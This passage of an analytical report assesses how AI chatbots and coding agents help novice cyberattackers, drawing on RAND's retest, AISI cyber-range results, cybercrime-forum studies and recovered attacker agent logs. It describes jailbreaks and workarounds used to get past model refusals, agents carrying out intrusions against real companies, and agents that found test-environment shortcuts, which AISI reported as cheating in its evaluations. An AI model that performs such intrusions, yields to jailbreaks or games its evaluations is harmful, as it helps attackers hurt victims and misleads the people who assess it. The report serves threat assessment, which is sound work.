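### RAND's retest

After the human trial, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the publicly available models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and that using the models cost less than $20 for all the challenges together. Nearly everyone in the human trial had failed the harder challenges with eight hours to work on them.

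The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, so the agent had to work out what to look for and which tools to use. The human operators did little except deal with hung processes. A process hangs when a command never finishes, for example because it is waiting for a keypress, and the agent may then wait indefinitely for output.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. They call this a piggy-back attack and warn that agents could exploit real systems in the same way if the owners have only partly repaired them after an earlier intrusion. If the retest's figures include that run, they understate the time and money that at least one challenge would have taken from a fresh start.

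They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that novices could not in 2025. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

### What changed between the two studies

The retest is strong evidence that someone without security knowledge could get these challenges solved, but weaker evidence about why, because RAND changed both the models and how they were used.

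| RAND's harder challenges | Models of 2025 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advises, person executes | Nearly everyone failed | No result |
| Agent executes | No result | Agent solved them all |

Results for the empty cells would show whether better advice or the agent's ability to act explains the change. Better advice would have been enough if novices with a 2026 chatbot solved most of the challenges, but if they still failed, the ability to act would be the main reason. Other evidence suggests that this ability matters a good deal. In the campus contest, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second among human teams that could all consult the same model.

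RAND did not recruit new novices either. Aguirre and colleagues measured the share of people who finished, while the retest showed that the models could finish with someone at the keyboard. The researchers who ran the retest had all worked on the human trial, so they knew that the challenges had solutions and probably had a good idea of what a stuck agent looks like. A real novice might stop a run that was about to succeed, or wait for hours on one that had hung.

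A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning novices to use the same 2026 model either as a chatbot or as an agent. The difference in completion between the two groups would measure how much having to carry out the attack themselves holds novices back.

### What the person still does

Sperisen and colleagues say that installing and running Claude Code may still intimidate some non-technical people, but that it is quickly getting easier, partly because chatbots can help. A chatbot's advice could therefore matter a great deal to a novice who uses it only to set up an agent, even if that novice could never carry out a whole attack by following such advice.

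Exercises may understate how hard it is to choose a target and a goal, because the organisers choose both. In Irregular's web challenges, agents did worse when the researchers gave them a broad scope, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code for ordinary work, success depended on how well users understood the problem, not on whether they had trained in coding. If the pattern also holds for crime, a novice who doesn't know what is valuable on a company's network will get less from an agent than an experienced criminal would.

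RAND's result shows that this understanding is unnecessary when the goal is clear and the agent can check whether it has reached it. Many technical steps meet both conditions, but deciding which stolen files are worth money does not.

### How quickly agents are improving

AISI measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses 80% reliability and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. A novice might need days for a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, or might never finish it.

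In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is growth of about 5.9 times a year. METR's data on software tasks, a broader but related skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

The best chatbots in RAND's trial date from August 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. At AISI's faster rate, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 between those dates, so better models probably account for part of the retest's success. But AISI's tasks measure what a model can do as an agent, and a better agent does not necessarily give a novice better advice.

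Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years, but Mythos Preview could do eight-hour tasks and appeared little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its day, but the test clearly no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the new models' limits.

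AISI could no longer measure how far beyond eight hours the models' horizons extended. The estimates are also rough, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest. The token limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. The Decoder reports that no model AISI tested could solve one longer exercise, The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens, 12 times the limit.

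The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

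The newest results come from a harder range, a simulated company with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI describes it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), and Constantin (2026) gives the typical times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
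| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin's title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took five hours and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 independent runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its ranges. The novice with the failed script could not do even a much simpler version of this work.

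Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also suggests that GPT-6 Astra recovers from failure better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, the model has to carry out a complete attack, which means planning, adapting and recovering when a step fails. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. On a harder set that uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category.

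### Models that anyone can download

AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a novice cannot simply buy the abilities it measured. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI tightened the safeguards for the public release and limits a more permissive version to approved security users. Because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, how soon novices get comparable help depends partly on how far those models lag behind.

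AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the seven-month gap less certain because it has few ranges.

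Opus 4.6 was one of the two models in RAND's retest, so an open-weight model could probably have solved many of the same challenges by the middle of 2026, although RAND did not test one. Cost would have been a minor obstacle. AISI estimates that a range attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of the open models.

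A newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out later in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But according to The Decoder, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on writing exploits and other offensive tasks, though it beat GLM-5.2. The length of the lag depends on the task and on how reliable the model has to be.

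Testers had GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If open-weight models remained four to seven months behind, an equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Targets without defenders

In all these tests, nobody was trying to stop the agent, a limitation that RAND's researchers point out themselves. Sperisen and colleagues say that capture-the-flag exercises may be approaching saturation, the point at which models solve so many of them that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. They want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though such tests are much more complex and expensive, and the results depend on the defenders' skill. They add that AI may also be helping defenders,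 which a test of attack alone cannot measure.

AISI says much the same about its earlier ranges, which lacked active defenders and defensive tools and did not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy partly meets this objection because it had automated security controls, but, as Thesis9 notes, it had no security team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. Although they had no login details, they in effect started with a foothold in the network.

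Defenders would reduce an agent's advantage from retrying quickly more than its advantage from succeeding more often per attempt. In the earlier example, where each failure carried a 10% risk of a lockout, an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt would get in at most 53% of the time, however many attempts it made. Retrying faster wouldn't raise that limit. An agent that also raised the chance of success per attempt to 50% would get in about 91% of the time. An exercise without defenders can't distinguish well between these two agents, because both eventually find the flag.

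Irregular's 22 short challenges test evasion, network attacks, and finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but succeeding once on a short task is much easier than staying hidden for 15 hours on a network that people are watching.

Agents sometimes find a flag by a route the organisers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In Irregular's web challenges, according to SC Media, an agent found a mistake in the test environment that exposed a database containing the flag, and submitted the flag. Real attackers take shortcuts too, as Irregular said in the agent's defence, but finding an accidental shortcut in a test environment is little evidence of whether the agent could have completed the intended attack.

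The lack of defenders matters less for a small firm with an unpatched server, which may have nobody watching its network, than for a bank, which has people watching around the clock. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once someone had gained access. A novice would still need to gain that access, which AISI gave the model at the start of its earlier ranges.

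## What people on cybercrime forums report

Unlike participants in the trials and contests, members of cybercrime forums choose their own tasks and write about the results. Beginners ask for help, sellers advertise tools and stolen data, and buyers complain when a product doesn't work. If chatbots were turning novices into capable attackers, we would expect some of those novices to boast about it and others to sell the method.

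Forum posts can also be used to test the three views about where novices get stuck. If beginners are indifferent to chatbots, that would suggest ready-made tools are enough for them. Complaints about code that doesn't work would suggest they get stuck on execution. If chatbots can coach people through execution, at least some beginners should describe an attack they finished that way.

### How researchers chose what to read

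The largest study, by Hughes and colleagues, draws on CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The researchers searched it for AI-related words and kept the threads that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. That left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many probably have little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", and a single match in one reply was enough to include the whole thread.

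Two of the researchers closely read about 3,200 of these threads, and one also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The sample included 300 threads drawn at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 drawn after software had grouped the threads by topic. The other 2,603 came from a language model's search of all 97,895 threads for discussion of "vibe coding" or "vibe hacking", in which a person describes what they want in ordinary language and the AI writes the code.

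The language model also sorted the threads it picked into categories, and it labelled 106 of them as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. That count can't be used to judge whether AI helps novices, because the researchers read the threads and found that the model had chosen the wrong category almost every time. They discarded the labels, although about 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant.

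They also distrust the model's selection because it overstated how common coding with AI was on the forums. It consisted mostly of long, detailed discussions of vibe coding, because they had asked the model for those. The random and topic-based samples showed that other uses, such as mass-producing web pages, were far more common.

A random sample can also miss rare cases. Even if none of 300 random threads described a novice getting past a barrier, the true share could be as high as 1%, which is nearly 1,000 threads in the full collection. The wider reading makes that many success stories less likely but does not rule out a few hundred.

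### Who gets something out of generated code

Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools mostly save time for people who can already program. These people now ask a chatbot instead of searching the web for an error message or looking up a command on a cheat sheet. Most of the success stories came from legitimate jobs and hobby projects. One forum member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for processing email, none of which did quite what they wanted, before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time.

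Members often warned that beginners could not expect the same. One wrote that without a basic grasp of programming, "you won't know what part of the code broke" and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. (The researchers reworded quotations to protect members' identities.)

The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better. When one member posted instructions for using the chatbot DeepSeek to help disguise malware, another replied that a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour if this was the next generation of malware.

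*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), a smaller study, reached similar conclusions from a different set of posts, collected by a commercial threat intelligence platform. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the study covered 2,264 messages from 1,661 people, in 163 threads on 21 forums, from January to July 2025. Contributors complained of frequent errors and invented functions, and stressed that turning generated snippets into working malware takes technical expertise. Much of the activity was on well-known forums such as XSS and Exploit, which attract more professional criminals, so the complaint isn't confined to beginner forums.

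Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, published in November 2023, reviewed four forums and found script kiddies who were eager to generate malware but often could not get past the chatbots' restrictions or understand errors in the code. One person on XSS used ChatGPT to help develop a scheme for spreading malware, but lacked the caution needed to avoid detection and posted screenshots that showed their full name and what appeared to be their face.

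About a year later, Sophos' follow-up, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, found members mocking one another for posting AI-written code. A prominent member accused another of "misleading noobs with the code that doesn't work". Models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, yet beginners kept having the same problems. That suggests the user's knowledge matters as well as the model's, although people may also have been attempting harder tasks.

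Experienced members have a motive to say that AI works only for the skilled, because technical skill earns respect on these forums and a tool that made it unnecessary would lower their status. Hughes and colleagues interpret some of these statements as attempts to keep skill at the centre of hacker culture. Complaints from beginners are better evidence, because a beginner gains nothing by admitting that the code was too difficult for them.

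### Scripts and rented services

Hughes and colleagues found that forum members still mostly rely on scripts and methods that other people have already made for tasks specific to cybercrime, and that low-skill members see little use for vibe coding by comparison. A tested script gives a novice fewer errors to interpret than new code that nobody has run.

The history of the cybercrime trade suggests that beginners struggled to execute attacks long before chatbots. When developers first sold attack tools to the public, many customers couldn't get them to work, and a second market developed for help configuring and operating them. Sellers then found it more profitable to operate the tools themselves and charge for the result. Customers who couldn't execute an attack ended up paying someone else to do it, which served them better than more explanation would have.

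Developers often sell a ready-made script while it works well and give it away once it becomes less effective. A beginner without money must therefore choose between AI-written code that may not run and a free script that defenders may already recognise. A chatbot could be more useful to that person than to someone who can pay for a current tool.

The study's finding is based on what forum members discussed, sold and recommended, not on counts of how often beginners succeeded with scripts and with AI. It is compatible with the gain that Che and colleagues measured in their experiment if generated code helps beginners more than web searches do but less than finished tools do.

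### Criminal chatbots

Some sellers offer chatbots made for crime. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in June 2023 and closed that August. Sophos found nine others in its 2023 review, along with accusations that several were scams. When closing WormGPT, its developer said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions. Even a reviewer who liked Evil-GPT, a $10 rival, said it was inaccurate on hacking questions and couldn't write complex malware.

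A year later, Sophos found only three new products. One had a broken link, another was unfinished, and a user dismissed the third as no different from normal ChatGPT.

In the 2025 threads, WormGPT still accounted for 26% of mentions of criminal AI products, almost two years after the original closed. Help Net Security reports that many of these products just sent the customer's question to a mainstream model with a jailbreak prompt. Buyers worried that the sellers were recording what they typed.

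Demand for these chatbots was strong. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and many excited posts from people who had got a chatbot to talk about illegal subjects, though mostly in very general terms. They found very little about what these people did next, and no significant evidence that the chatbots had taught novices to hack or helped them build working tools. Interest fell after early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead.

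This is poor evidence about chatbot advice in general. If most criminal chatbots were resold or inferior versions of ordinary ones, a beginner who wanted a good explanation would have done better with an ordinary one. Still, the volume of requests counts against the idea that low-skill people are uninterested in AI because their existing tools are good enough. Many of them wanted help but reported no results.

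### Learning from other people

Hughes and colleagues think commentators have overstated the role of jailbroken chatbots as hacking teachers, partly because people come to the forums for more than information. New members also want company, a reputation and a place in a community with its own jokes and values. They start as unskilled "skids", and some learn by spending time around more knowledgeable members. One member who complained about chatbot posts said they came to the forum for human interaction and could find a chatbot elsewhere.

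Experienced forum members can also supply things that a chatbot lacks. They may know which seller is dishonest or which method stopped working last week, and may be willing to buy what the beginner has stolen. Those contacts could matter more than technical lessons for making money, the last step of an attack.

But this evidence comes from people who chose to join a forum. Someone who prefers to learn alone from a chatbot has no reason to join, so the researchers would miss them. Members have complained about falling traffic, which they blame on Google's AI summaries. If some beginners now ask a chatbot instead, the forums would gradually lose the people chatbots help most, and the remaining members would look more attached to human teachers than beginners in general are.

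### What guardrails do to beginners

Early jailbreaks were easy to find, but by late 2024 forum members were frustrated. Hughes and colleagues report that working jailbreaks had become scarce and usually lasted a week or a few days. Some members switched to open-weight models, which stay the same after download, so a jailbreak keeps working. These members found the models slower and less capable, and needed substantial hardware to run them.

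By the second quarter of 2026, the workarounds had become more elaborate. One member shared a method that connected several pieces of software and switched between two models partway through an answer. Setting this up takes more skill than a novice usually has. Guardrails may therefore hold back beginners more than experienced users, who can also divide a job into ordinary programming tasks that no model would refuse.

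Hughes and colleagues also cite what people pay for as evidence. In 2023, one seller charged $1 each for fake nude pictures of real women, a business that depends on customers being unable to make the pictures themselves. The researchers suggest tracking such prices to see whether guardrails are working.

If guardrails do obstruct beginners, some of the failures on the forums happened because the advice was restricted, and they don't show that unrestricted advice would also fail. This obstacle may also have shrunk since 2025, because open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones, so a beginner who can run one gives up less quality.

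### Where in a fraud people talk about AI

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, using data up to January 2026. They ordered the communities by stage of fraud, from technical preparation to money laundering, and counted the posts and comments containing any of 32 AI-related terms.

| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
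|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Exploiting banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI appeared in only 0.30% of the content, and 62% of the mentions were in the hacking community. The banking and laundering communities had only three and five mentions. Their small size does not explain these low counts, because at the overall rate they would have had about 19 and 33.

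People who carry out frauds might say less in public. Posts about banks attract few replies, and Sundriyal and colleagues think much of that business happens in private messages. That explanation works less well for laundering, because posts about it draw more replies than any others in the study. The researchers can't say why, though people may be asking detailed questions about their own situations. Members did discuss laundering with one another, but they almost never mentioned AI.

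These figures fit the pattern from the trials, in which AI helped more with starting than with finishing. But mentions of ChatGPT don't measure how much members benefit from it, and a member who uses it to write a message to a bank may see no reason to say so. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the low numbers reflect a real limit, a delay or members not mentioning their use.

### Posts from 2026

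Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. If all the additional threads were new, AI-related threads were appearing about four times as fast in 2026 as over the previous three years. The extended search may also have picked up older threads, so the increase could be smaller.

From January, vibe coding with Claude became common on the forums, as it did in the legitimate software industry. Members mostly used it for the general programming that any online business needs. Many complaints from newcomers suggested that they still needed considerable expertise to get anything useful out of it. Members also discussed agents, but mainly for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. The researchers found that only people who were already skilled used the new tools effectively.

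The evidence in this part of the study is weaker than in the rest. The researchers read 575 threads, of which a language model had selected 548. They had warned that the model's picks in the earlier sample were misleading, and the same could be true here.

Since January, forum members have often announced that they finished a piece of software with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This suggests that their main obstacle had shifted from writing the code to finding customers. We don't know how many of them were novices, and finishing a program is not the same as breaking into a computer. But if beginners are among them, the 2023 complaint that they couldn't get generated code to work is becoming less widespread.

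Novices could also benefit if their targets become easier to attack. Ben Collier, who co-wrote the study, said in a University of Edinburgh statement in May 2026 that the immediate danger comes from companies and individuals who adopt poorly secured AI systems, because criminals could then attack them with little effort or skill. In the simple model, this would raise a novice's chance of success at the execution steps even if the novice learned nothing. The forums contain little sign of this so far, apart from minor discussion of vibe-coded websites that are easy to break into.

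### Whether successful users would stay silent

Hughes and colleagues accept that people who find a profitable method have good reason not to publish it, but argue that real gains from AI would have become visible anyway. AI attracts so much attention that sellers would advertise proven results, and anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable way for beginners to gain skill would win great respect. The researchers would also expect other members to start selling guides, adaptations and services. They note that members do share this kind of material where AI has clearly changed a business, such as filling websites with generated text to earn advertising money.

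The argument from sales is stronger for tools than for advice. A seller can charge for a program that nobody else has, but a beginner who learned to hack by asking ChatGPT has little to sell, because everyone else can ask ChatGPT too. For example, when forum members in the study asked for AI agents to browse online marketplaces, others told them to use mainstream companies' products. No local market developed because people could already get the tool elsewhere.

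A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret. Posts about generating articles with AI peaked early and then fell steadily, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the methods had matured and worked. Posts about criminal chatbots also fell, which they attribute to disappointment. Both interpretations are reasonable, because people had posted working methods for generating articles and hardly any for hacking with criminal chatbots. But they depend on what the posts contained, and we can't determine from the number of threads alone whether a technique succeeded.

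Beginners on these forums like to show off, and they can easily claim success under a false name, so we would expect boasts if chatbots had helped many of them a lot. Many thousands of posts contain few believable claims from novices. This is evidence that large gains were uncommon among the people who post there, at least up to the end of 2025.

Forum posts also don't show what happened to people who stopped posting. On Dread, 91% of accounts were active in no more than two of the six stages of fraud that Sundriyal and colleagues defined, and the typical account in this group made two posts or comments within a single day. Contributors to the 2025 threads wrote fewer than 1.5 messages each on average. A beginner who asks how to fix a script and never returns may have given up or may have got it working.

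More serious groups work in private, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, and some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. The absence of professional gangs from the forums matters less for a question about novices than for a study of cybercrime as a whole. A move to Discord or Telegram could matter more if young beginners now start there and never visit a traditional forum.

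The most important limit of the forum data may be the period it covers. The main sample ends in December 2025, before RAND's agent solved the challenges that had defeated nearly all of RAND's human participants, and before most of the documented cases of criminals using agents. The extension to July 2026 covers a few months of those newer tools but ends before GPT-6 Astra. The forums are therefore much better evidence about chatbots and code assistants than about agents. For agents, logs of what attackers typed are more useful because they do not depend on anyone's decision to post.

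## Recovered chat logs and incident reports

Coding agents such as Claude Code keep a local log of what the user typed, the commands the agent ran and the results. An investigator who obtains an attacker's log can see which steps came from the attacker and which came from the agent. Forum posts and victims' reports rarely include this information.

### How attackers' sessions come to light

Most of these records surface because an attacker made a mistake. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, described a large collection of them from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had accidentally exposed these computers online. In other cases, a ransomware gang left a server open to the internet, and the owner of a hijacked server copied the intruder's files before cleaning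 it. AI companies can also examine accounts on their own services. Anthropic did so before reporting that attackers had used Claude in autonomous operations, which The Hacker News covered in *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026).

Careless attackers are the most likely to appear in recovered logs. Suppose that 200 novices and 800 experienced attackers use agents, and that 5% of the novices but only 0.5% of the experienced attackers leave their logs exposed. Investigators would recover ten logs from novices and four from the others, so novices would account for 71% of the logs but only 20% of the attackers. These numbers are invented, but recovered logs would overrepresent novices whenever novices are more careless than experienced attackers.

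Recovered logs also omit failed attempts. A novice who installs an agent, fails and gives up leaves no victim to start an investigation, and a security company that came across the log would have little reason to publish it. Recovered logs therefore cannot be used to calculate a completion rate like the one from RAND's human trial.

Recovered chat logs and incident reports contain little plain advice. Someone who asks a chatbot in a web browser how a flaw works, and then types the commands themselves, leaves no agent log on the server they attack from. Only the AI company has a record of that conversation. Most public cases therefore involve agents and generated code, which may not reflect the true mix of uses.

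The largest gap in these records is that they don't show what the attackers would have done without AI. Investigators have to infer this from what an attacker didn't understand, or from what happened when a model stopped helping. Models sometimes refused, but attackers usually got around the refusals with little effort.

### Code for people who cannot write it

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. The company concluded that the seller depended on AI and, without Claude, appeared unable to write or repair central parts of the program, such as the encryption and the features that help it escape analysis.

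A program offered for sale may not sell, but if it does, its buyers get a ready-made tool. The help one person got from a chatbot then benefits people who may never have used one. Sellers also have little reason to say where their code came from, which may explain some of the forum users' scepticism about AI-written malware.

Cisco Talos describes an operator who knew little about programming but asked a chatbot for a denial-of-service tool and got one that worked. The machines meant to take part in the attacks later had trouble connecting, and the program was too large for the server. The operator could report these problems but gave only very basic instructions for changing the software. The operator already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, though it isn't clear from the published conversation how.

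As the purpose became clearer, the model increasingly refused to continue, but by then it had delivered the basic tool. After that, the operator had to keep persuading it to make repairs. The refusals and the operator's lack of skill together held the project back, because a competent programmer could have made the repairs without asking. Most of the progress stopped when the model stopped helping, which is about as close as the logs come to showing what a novice would do without AI.

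Another operator in the collection knew a great deal about bulk email and much less about programming. This person had an AI build a mass-mailing system, sometimes with instructions as short as "u do it". The mail failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and the AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing faults introduced by its own earlier changes. The operator showed little interest in reading the code but knew how email behaves, and so often caught errors by noticing implausible output, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The person with the denial-of-service tool had no comparable knowledge.

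### Low success rates and long target lists

React2Shell is a critical flaw in software that many websites use. Cisco Talos recovered the files of a French-speaking operator who used AI to gather public research on the flaw and expand published exploit code into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. Talos rated the operator as novice to intermediate at software development but intermediate at running intrusions. The operator could already run large scans and organise stolen data, and mainly lacked the ability to develop the software.

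The target list held 9,180 hosts, and the file names indicate that the operator took data from 54 systems, or about one in 170. At that rate, an attack on a single chosen company would almost certainly fail, but the operator could still steal data by trying thousands of hosts. The ratio doesn't cover the whole operation, because other files refer to much longer lists and to earlier results.

The code was poor in places. It mislabelled vulnerabilities, its detection logic broke easily, and some features did not match their names. The operator could tolerate these faults because there were thousands of hosts to try. Talos recovered no conversation in this case, so we know what the AI helped to produce but not how often the operator had to correct it.

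The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a larger operation against the same flaw, run with the help of Claude Code and another agent system. The operation scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. It is hard to tell how much AI added to either operation, because exploit code for React2Shell was already public, and in the 1990s a published script alone could set off waves of break-ins.

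In February 2026, Amazon reported a campaign that shows more clearly where such an attacker gets stuck. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical skill used commercial AI services while breaking into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic in and out of a company's network. The attacker didn't need a software flaw, because the firewalls had weak passwords and login pages exposed to the internet.

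AI wrote tools and attack plans for this person. At least once, the attacker gave a model the layout of a victim's internal network and asked for a step-by-step plan for reaching more machines. This is called lateral movement, and the NCSC had forecast that AI would not help less-skilled attackers with it. The attacker did get further into some networks, but largely failed at anything beyond the simplest routes. When systems were patched or well protected, the attacker moved on to easier ones.

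### A thousand sessions and 14 companies

The fullest record of a low-skilled attacker comes from OALABS, a group of malware researchers. In June 2026, a friend of the group found an intruder using one of the friend's servers to attack other organisations, and copied the intruder's working directory. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 agent sessions from that directory, along with tools and files that document break-ins at 14 or more companies.

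The attacker used Claude Code for nearly everything and often typed instructions as vague as "recon this". According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the agent then researched the services that a target exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code, checked that the access worked, and collected data and passwords. It also wrote a report on each breached target, with an estimate of the data's value.

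In the simple model's terms, the agent supplied the knowledge steps and most of the execution steps. RAND's retest had found the same in exercises, but here the targets were real companies. The AI models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least a generation behind the best available by then.

The logs aren't enough to calculate a success rate. He entered fourteen companies over 1,000 sessions, roughly one for every 70, but a single target could take many sessions, and the published accounts don't include the number of companies he tried and failed to enter.

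His skill level is also uncertain. OALABS judged it partly from his vague prompts, but an expert in a hurry might type the same thing. He also seems to have repeatedly taken over other people's Claude installations. The one on the friend's server had belonged to a software developer, whose own server an intruder compromised in February. That history would have given him some experience of attacking computers by June, although AI may have done much of the earlier work too. Still, the researchers read far more of his conversations than they published, and they concluded that the agent provided structure and technical execution that he appeared to lack.

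Other logs show agents failing at technical steps. Cisco Talos describes a junior-to-intermediate security worker, some of whose testing may have been legitimate. The worker's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in. In another case, an agent took more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking user and found a way to watch recordings from live camera services without an account. It then tried to take control of a server with exploit code for a different flaw. The service seemed to crash repeatedly, but the agent never got into the server.

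### What an experienced gang gained

Aurora, also spelled Aur0ra, is a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that began claiming victims in 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found one of the gang's servers open to the internet. It held 28 chat sessions with the agent in the coding tool Cursor, which was running Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*, a Reuters story on Ynetnews, dates the sessions to between 8 April and 21 May.

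The gang gave the agent much more to start with than the OALABS attacker did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, the operators supplied login details or an existing route into each victim's network. The agent scanned the network, found out what each account could do and tried to gain more access. Most of its commands failed at first, and while some worked after several revisions, others never did.

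The security company Sophos recovered further evidence in late August. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that in some networks the gang's AI agents gained control of the system that manages users and computers across the company. People still broke into the networks and launched the ransomware. An operator also told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and to try "other, less noisy, methods". Repeated guesses set off alarms, and a novice who didn't know that would probably have let the agent continue.

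Many of the gang's other instructions, such as "Find any working passwords", were as terse as the low-skilled attacker's, so we can't identify a novice from short prompts alone. The difference in skill appears when the agent does something unwise and the person has to notice.

Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the agent probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. This is an informed guess, since nobody timed the gang without the agent, and it appears to cover only the manual work that the agent took over. If the agent handled half of the work and made that half 50% faster, the whole attack would take about 17% less time. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) interprets the case as experienced criminals cutting out slow manual steps. Speed would be the wrong measure for the OALABS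 attacker if he could not have completed the break-ins without AI.

Published counts of Aurora's victims range from seven to 33, mostly because the sources count different things. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* covers everything one member of the gang did over four months, with or without AI. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) also gives a figure from Ransomware.live, a public tracker of ransomware gangs.

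| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Companies that Reuters says the gang hacked with Cursor's help, six of which it identified | Ynetnews |
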